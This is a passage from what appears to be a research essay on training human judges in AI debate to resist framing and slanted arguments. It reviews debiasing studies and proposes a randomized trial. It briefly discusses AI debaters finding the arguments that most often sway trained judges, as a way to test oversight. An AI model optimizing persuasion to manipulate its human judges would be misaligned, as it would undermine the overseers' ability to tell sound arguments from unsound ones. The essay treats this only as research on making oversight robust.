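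Four weeks later, neither kind of training had significantly improved answers to the framing question (p = 0.59). But each test had only one such question. With about 50 people in a group, even a simple comparison of final scores has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a 20-point improvement. The trial provides little support for training against framing and only weak evidence that such training fails, though the Argentine study of medical training was also discouraging.

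Other researchers have tried to change how people think while they make a decision. One method is causal mapping, in which a person writes down the relevant factors and draws arrows to show which affect which. In *Breaking the frame*, Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues (1999) gave management students a detailed business scenario, worded either positively or negatively. Some students drew a map before choosing what to do, and others drew it afterwards. If mapping helps, the wording should affect the first group's choices less. After two experiments, the researchers concluded that mapping is an effective way to limit the damage from framing.

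Wright and Goodwin (2002), in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*, disputed the design of the experiments and their relevance to real business decisions. They reported eliminating the framing effect by telling people to think harder and by using respondents with management experience. If an instruction works as well as a map, the map may be unnecessary. Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues (2002) replied in *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making* that ample evidence supported their original conclusions.

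Students who drew a map first also spent longer on the scenario before choosing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of mapping from the effect of time. A better control group would spend the same time on the scenario without drawing a map.

Instructions to think do not reliably reduce framing effects either. Thomas and Millar, in *Reducing the Framing Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, favor encouraging analytic thinking. But framing effects did not shrink overall when LeBoeuf and Shafir asked participants for reasons, or when Schwitzgebel and Cushman told participants to consider opposing arguments.

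Considering the opposite, which means asking why one's first judgment might be wrong, has a better record with other biases. Korteling and colleagues say it has reduced several of them, but the results vary. A 2019 review, *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making*, includes one study of the method, which found no effect on decisions. Aczel and colleagues warn that it can backfire if people have to list too many counterarguments. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth objection may conclude that the original judgment was sound.

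### Whether the improvement lasts

In both of Morewedge and colleagues' experiments, about three quarters of the game's immediate effect remained after two or three months. But about a fifth of the participants didn't complete the later test, and those who did may have been more interested in the training.

Korteling and colleagues looked for every study that had tested people at least two weeks after training. They found only 12 articles, 11 of which used games or videos, mostly aimed at the same few biases. Only the trial by Aczel and colleagues included framing. No study tested people more than 12 weeks after training, and the reviewers recommend following people for at least a year. They also suspect that some unsuccessful trials were never published.

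Repeating the training may help. In three of the four studies that Korteling and colleagues cite on this point, people who played a game twice became less biased than people who played it once. Debate judges would probably work for months, so an organization could give them refresher sessions.

Much longer training can have effects that last beyond a year. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared a semester-long class in critical thinking with other introductory philosophy classes, using 397 students in all. The class reduced four errors:

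- letting money or effort already spent influence a decision
- inferring causes from correlations
- overlooking what one gives up by choosing an option
- ignoring the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The differences were larger than 0.8 standard deviations and were still present after at least 16 months, when students answered new questions. The researchers compared existing classes instead of assigning students at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The class did not reduce a fifth error, the gambler's fallacy.

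The teaching method would suit debate judges. Students first learned each rule through an easy case, where almost everyone applied it correctly, and committed themselves to it. For the rest of the semester they practiced on harder cases, with the rules mixed together so they had to work out which one applied. Rhymes such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses" helped them remember the rules. A judge who had learned that one might notice the flaw in Bob's argument about speed cameras, which relied on an unusually bad year for accidents.

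### Whether it carries over to new problems

A judge who learns to resist a trick in a course's examples may still fall for it in an unfamiliar debate. Researchers therefore distinguish improvement on similar test questions from transfer, which means applying a skill to different kinds of tasks. Korteling and colleagues counted only one of the 12 articles they reviewed as a real test of transfer. In that article, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) trained graduate business students in Paris with the game from Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment.

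In one of their ordinary classes, the students had to decide whether a racing team should race or withdraw, a problem modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without failures. The first graph alone was inconclusive, but comparing the two showed that an engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold. Nobody told the students that the exercise was related to the game.

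Of the 182 students who had already played the training game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 24. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally described trained students as 29% less likely to race, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the percentages. The 19% is the relative reduction in the share of students who raced (13.4/72.2). Korteling and colleagues misread it as the share of students whom training helped.

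Students signed up for sessions themselves, and the session date determined whether they played the game before or after the class. Better decision-makers might have signed up earlier, and the trained group did have slightly higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), at 2.44 against 2.18 out of three. The training effect remained after adjusting for those scores, and also among the 94 students who played within three days of the class, before or after. In that group, 48% of the trained and 73% of the untrained students chose to race. These results make selection a less likely explanation, though only random assignment could rule it out.

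The experiment provides less evidence about how long transfer lasts. Among the 57 students who had played at least 43 days earlier, 63% chose to race. That is 9 points below the untrained group, with a standard error of about 8 points. The rate also did not differ significantly from that of students who had played more recently. The data are compatible with both an effect that lasts and one that mostly fades.

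Korteling and colleagues object that the students may have learned only to look for evidence against a hypothesis, without becoming less prone to confirmation bias in general. Morewedge and colleagues tested six forms of confirmation bias, of which the game taught three, and their results partly answer this objection. Right after training, people had improved about as much on the untaught forms (0.79 standard deviations) as on the taught ones (0.78), and eight weeks later the improvement on the untaught forms was still 0.65. The skill was therefore broader than a rule for one kind of puzzle, although both sets of questions came from the same family of tests.

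A trick could also be useful to a judge. Someone who always asks what the missing half of the data shows would catch many misleading arguments. Debaters would adapt to such a judge. Training has an advantage over screening here, because an organization could add the debaters' latest successful techniques to its course without replacing its judges, though the course would still lag behind the debaters.

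### Better judgment or more distrust

Withdrawing was the right answer for everyone in the racing exercise, so a student whom the game had made more cautious about everything would also have withdrawn. Trained students were less confident in their answers, whichever they chose. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers respond to the worry about overcorrection by pointing out that training led more students to the best decision. That shows training helped with this problem, but they would need a second exercise, in which the team ought to race, to learn whether it improved judgment or only increased caution.

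The critical thinking class raises the same question, because each of its rules forbids some inference. A student who rejected every claim about causes would never infer a cause from a correlation, but would also reject the results of good experiments. Bishop and colleagues recognized this problem and added a check for general skepticism, which an earlier version of their study lacked.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates the two possibilities. Suppose a judge forms an impression of how strong each argument is and accepts any argument above a threshold. For an untrained judge, impressions of each kind of argument are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for unsound arguments and 1 for sound ones, and the threshold is 0.

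Training could raise the threshold to 1 without changing the impressions. It could also move the two averages further apart, to 0 and 2, so that sound arguments stand out more. The table compares the results.

| Judge | Accepts sound arguments | Rejects unsound arguments | Right overall, if half are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (averages 0 and 1, threshold 0) | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| More skeptical (averages 0 and 1, threshold 1) | 50% | 84% | 67% |
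| More discerning (averages 0 and 2, threshold 1) | 84% | 84% | 84% |

A test made up only of bad arguments would give the skeptical and discerning judges the same excellent score, although the skeptical judge is no more accurate than before. Researchers can measure discernment from the two acceptance rates. Let *z*(*p*) be the number of standard deviations above average at which a proportion *p* of a normal distribution lies below. Then

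discernment = *z*(share of sound arguments accepted) − *z*(share of unsound arguments accepted).

For the untrained judge this is *z*(0.84) − *z*(0.50) = 1 − 0 = 1. For the skeptical judge it is *z*(0.50) − *z*(0.16) = 0 − (−1) = 1, and for the discerning judge it is 1 − (−1) = 2.

Skepticism does less harm when the judge must choose between two speakers than when the judge accepts or rejects one small step. In the second case, it mainly hurts the honest side. If every debate ended at one leaf, an honest Alice would lose 16% of her debates before the skeptical judge was trained and 50% afterward.

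The same test should apply to inoculation, which trains people by showing them weakened examples of manipulation so that they can resist stronger ones later. A course that shows judges only manipulative arguments may teach them that most arguments are manipulative. Including honest arguments, some of them emotional or technical but correct, would give judges practice at accepting arguments as well as rejecting them.

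Forecasting is a harder test of training because forecasters lose points for doubting things that happen. The Good Judgment Project's training in probability produced lasting gains, which doubt alone could explain only if most of the events being forecast didn't happen. These gains are a good reason to expect that training can improve judgment itself, although forecasters don't face opponents who are trying to mislead them.

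### Changing the task instead

An organization could also change what its judges see or have to do, rather than train them. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, in *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions*, distinguish debiasing from choice architecture, which changes how people receive options and make choices.

Fuel economy is a simple example. Over 100 miles, improving a car from 16 to 20 miles per gallon saves more fuel than improving one from 34 to 50, which surprises most people. The first improvement reduces fuel use from 6.25 to 5 gallons, and the second from about 2.9 to 2. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which people judged such improvements more accurately when they saw gallons per 100 miles. People needed no training for this, so the benefit didn't depend on remembering a lesson.

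The same approach works on some framing effects. According to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, earlier research suggests that the effects arise only when the options' descriptions don't match across the two versions. Stating both "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will not be saved" in each version would make the descriptions match. Diagrams can also help. In one experiment, police officers judged a counterterrorism technique to be more accurate when it was described positively than when it was described negatively, but the difference disappeared when they saw the figures as a grid of icons.

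The table lists several possible changes. The experiments with debate judges did not test any of them against slanted wording.

| Change to the task | Evidence on framing | How a debate could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Give both forms of a number | Can remove the effect | Software adds "wrong in 25%" to "right in 75%" |
| Show figures as a diagram | Removed the effect among police officers | Software draws success and failure rates |
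| Require reasons | No overall reduction in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment | The judge explains each verdict |
| Draw a causal map | Disputed by Wright and Goodwin | The judge maps the argument before ruling |
| Use a checklist or explicit criteria | Mainly tested on other errors | The judge records whether each side answered the other's main points |

Aczel and colleagues say that checklists and quantitative models have repeatedly reduced human error. The review of social work research found that a nomogram (a chart for combining pieces of evidence into a probability) and a specially designed online course both reduced errors. These results make a checklist for debate judges worth trying, but they don't show that it would reduce framing effects.

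Organizations may choose training too readily because it is easy to arrange. CREST's *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement*, which draws on 38 studies, warns that training against prejudice often changes what people know or say without consistently making their decisions fairer. Prejudice is a different kind of bias from susceptibility to framing, but an organization that tested only what its debate judges had learned could similarly fail to notice that their decisions hadn't improved.

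As critics cited by Morewedge and colleagues point out, however, changes to the task tend to reduce bias in one context at a time. Software that converts percentages, for instance, does nothing about other kinds of rhetoric. Debaters could also learn to satisfy a checklist, for example by giving every objection a reply that sounds adequate. It therefore makes sense to let software handle numbers and to train judges for the tricks that software can't catch.

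### A trial of judge training

Researchers could test the argument for training directly with a randomized trial of three groups. The first group would take a course built around practice and feedback. The second would spend the same time on an unrelated course and judge practice debates without feedback. The third would do the same as the second, but software would add both forms of every number to the debates they read. Comparing the groups would show whether training helps more than ordinary practice, and whether a cheaper change to the task helps as much as training.

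Everyone would then judge 40 new debates on questions whose answers the researchers knew. Each debate would have two versions with the same evidence and reasoning, one slanted towards each speaker. Each judge would see one version, chosen at random, with the slant favoring the truthful side half of the time. Half of the debates would use slanting techniques taught in the course and half would use others, to test whether the training transfers to techniques it didn't cover.

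Researchers would score stability by the gap between verdicts under the two slants, as when testing candidates. Suppose training reduced this gap by 35%, from 17.2 points to about 11.2. With the same spread between judges as in the screening example, the gap's true variance is 0.04. With 20 verdicts under each slant, chance adds about 0.25/20 + 0.25/20 = 0.025. For an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point improvement, each group would need

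2 × (2.8 / 0.06)² × (0.04 + 0.025) ≈ 280 people,

where 2.8 is the number of standard errors that gives this chance at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers would need to repeat the test after six months or a year with 40 new debates. If a fifth of the participants dropped out, as in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments, each group would have to start with about 350. At the rate Liu and colleagues paid, the first round of judging would cost about $190,000 and the second about $150,000. That is expensive for a psychology study but small compared with the cost of training an advanced AI system.

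The trial would measure accuracy as well as stability. A few extra debates would test whether judges still responded to changes in the evidence. Judges would also assess a set of short arguments, half of them sound, to show whether the course had made them better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones or only more reluctant to accept any argument.

If the trained group did better on all of these measures, researchers could let AI debaters practice against it, keep the arguments that won most often, and test those arguments on trained judges who had not seen them. The gap in that final test would be the most relevant.
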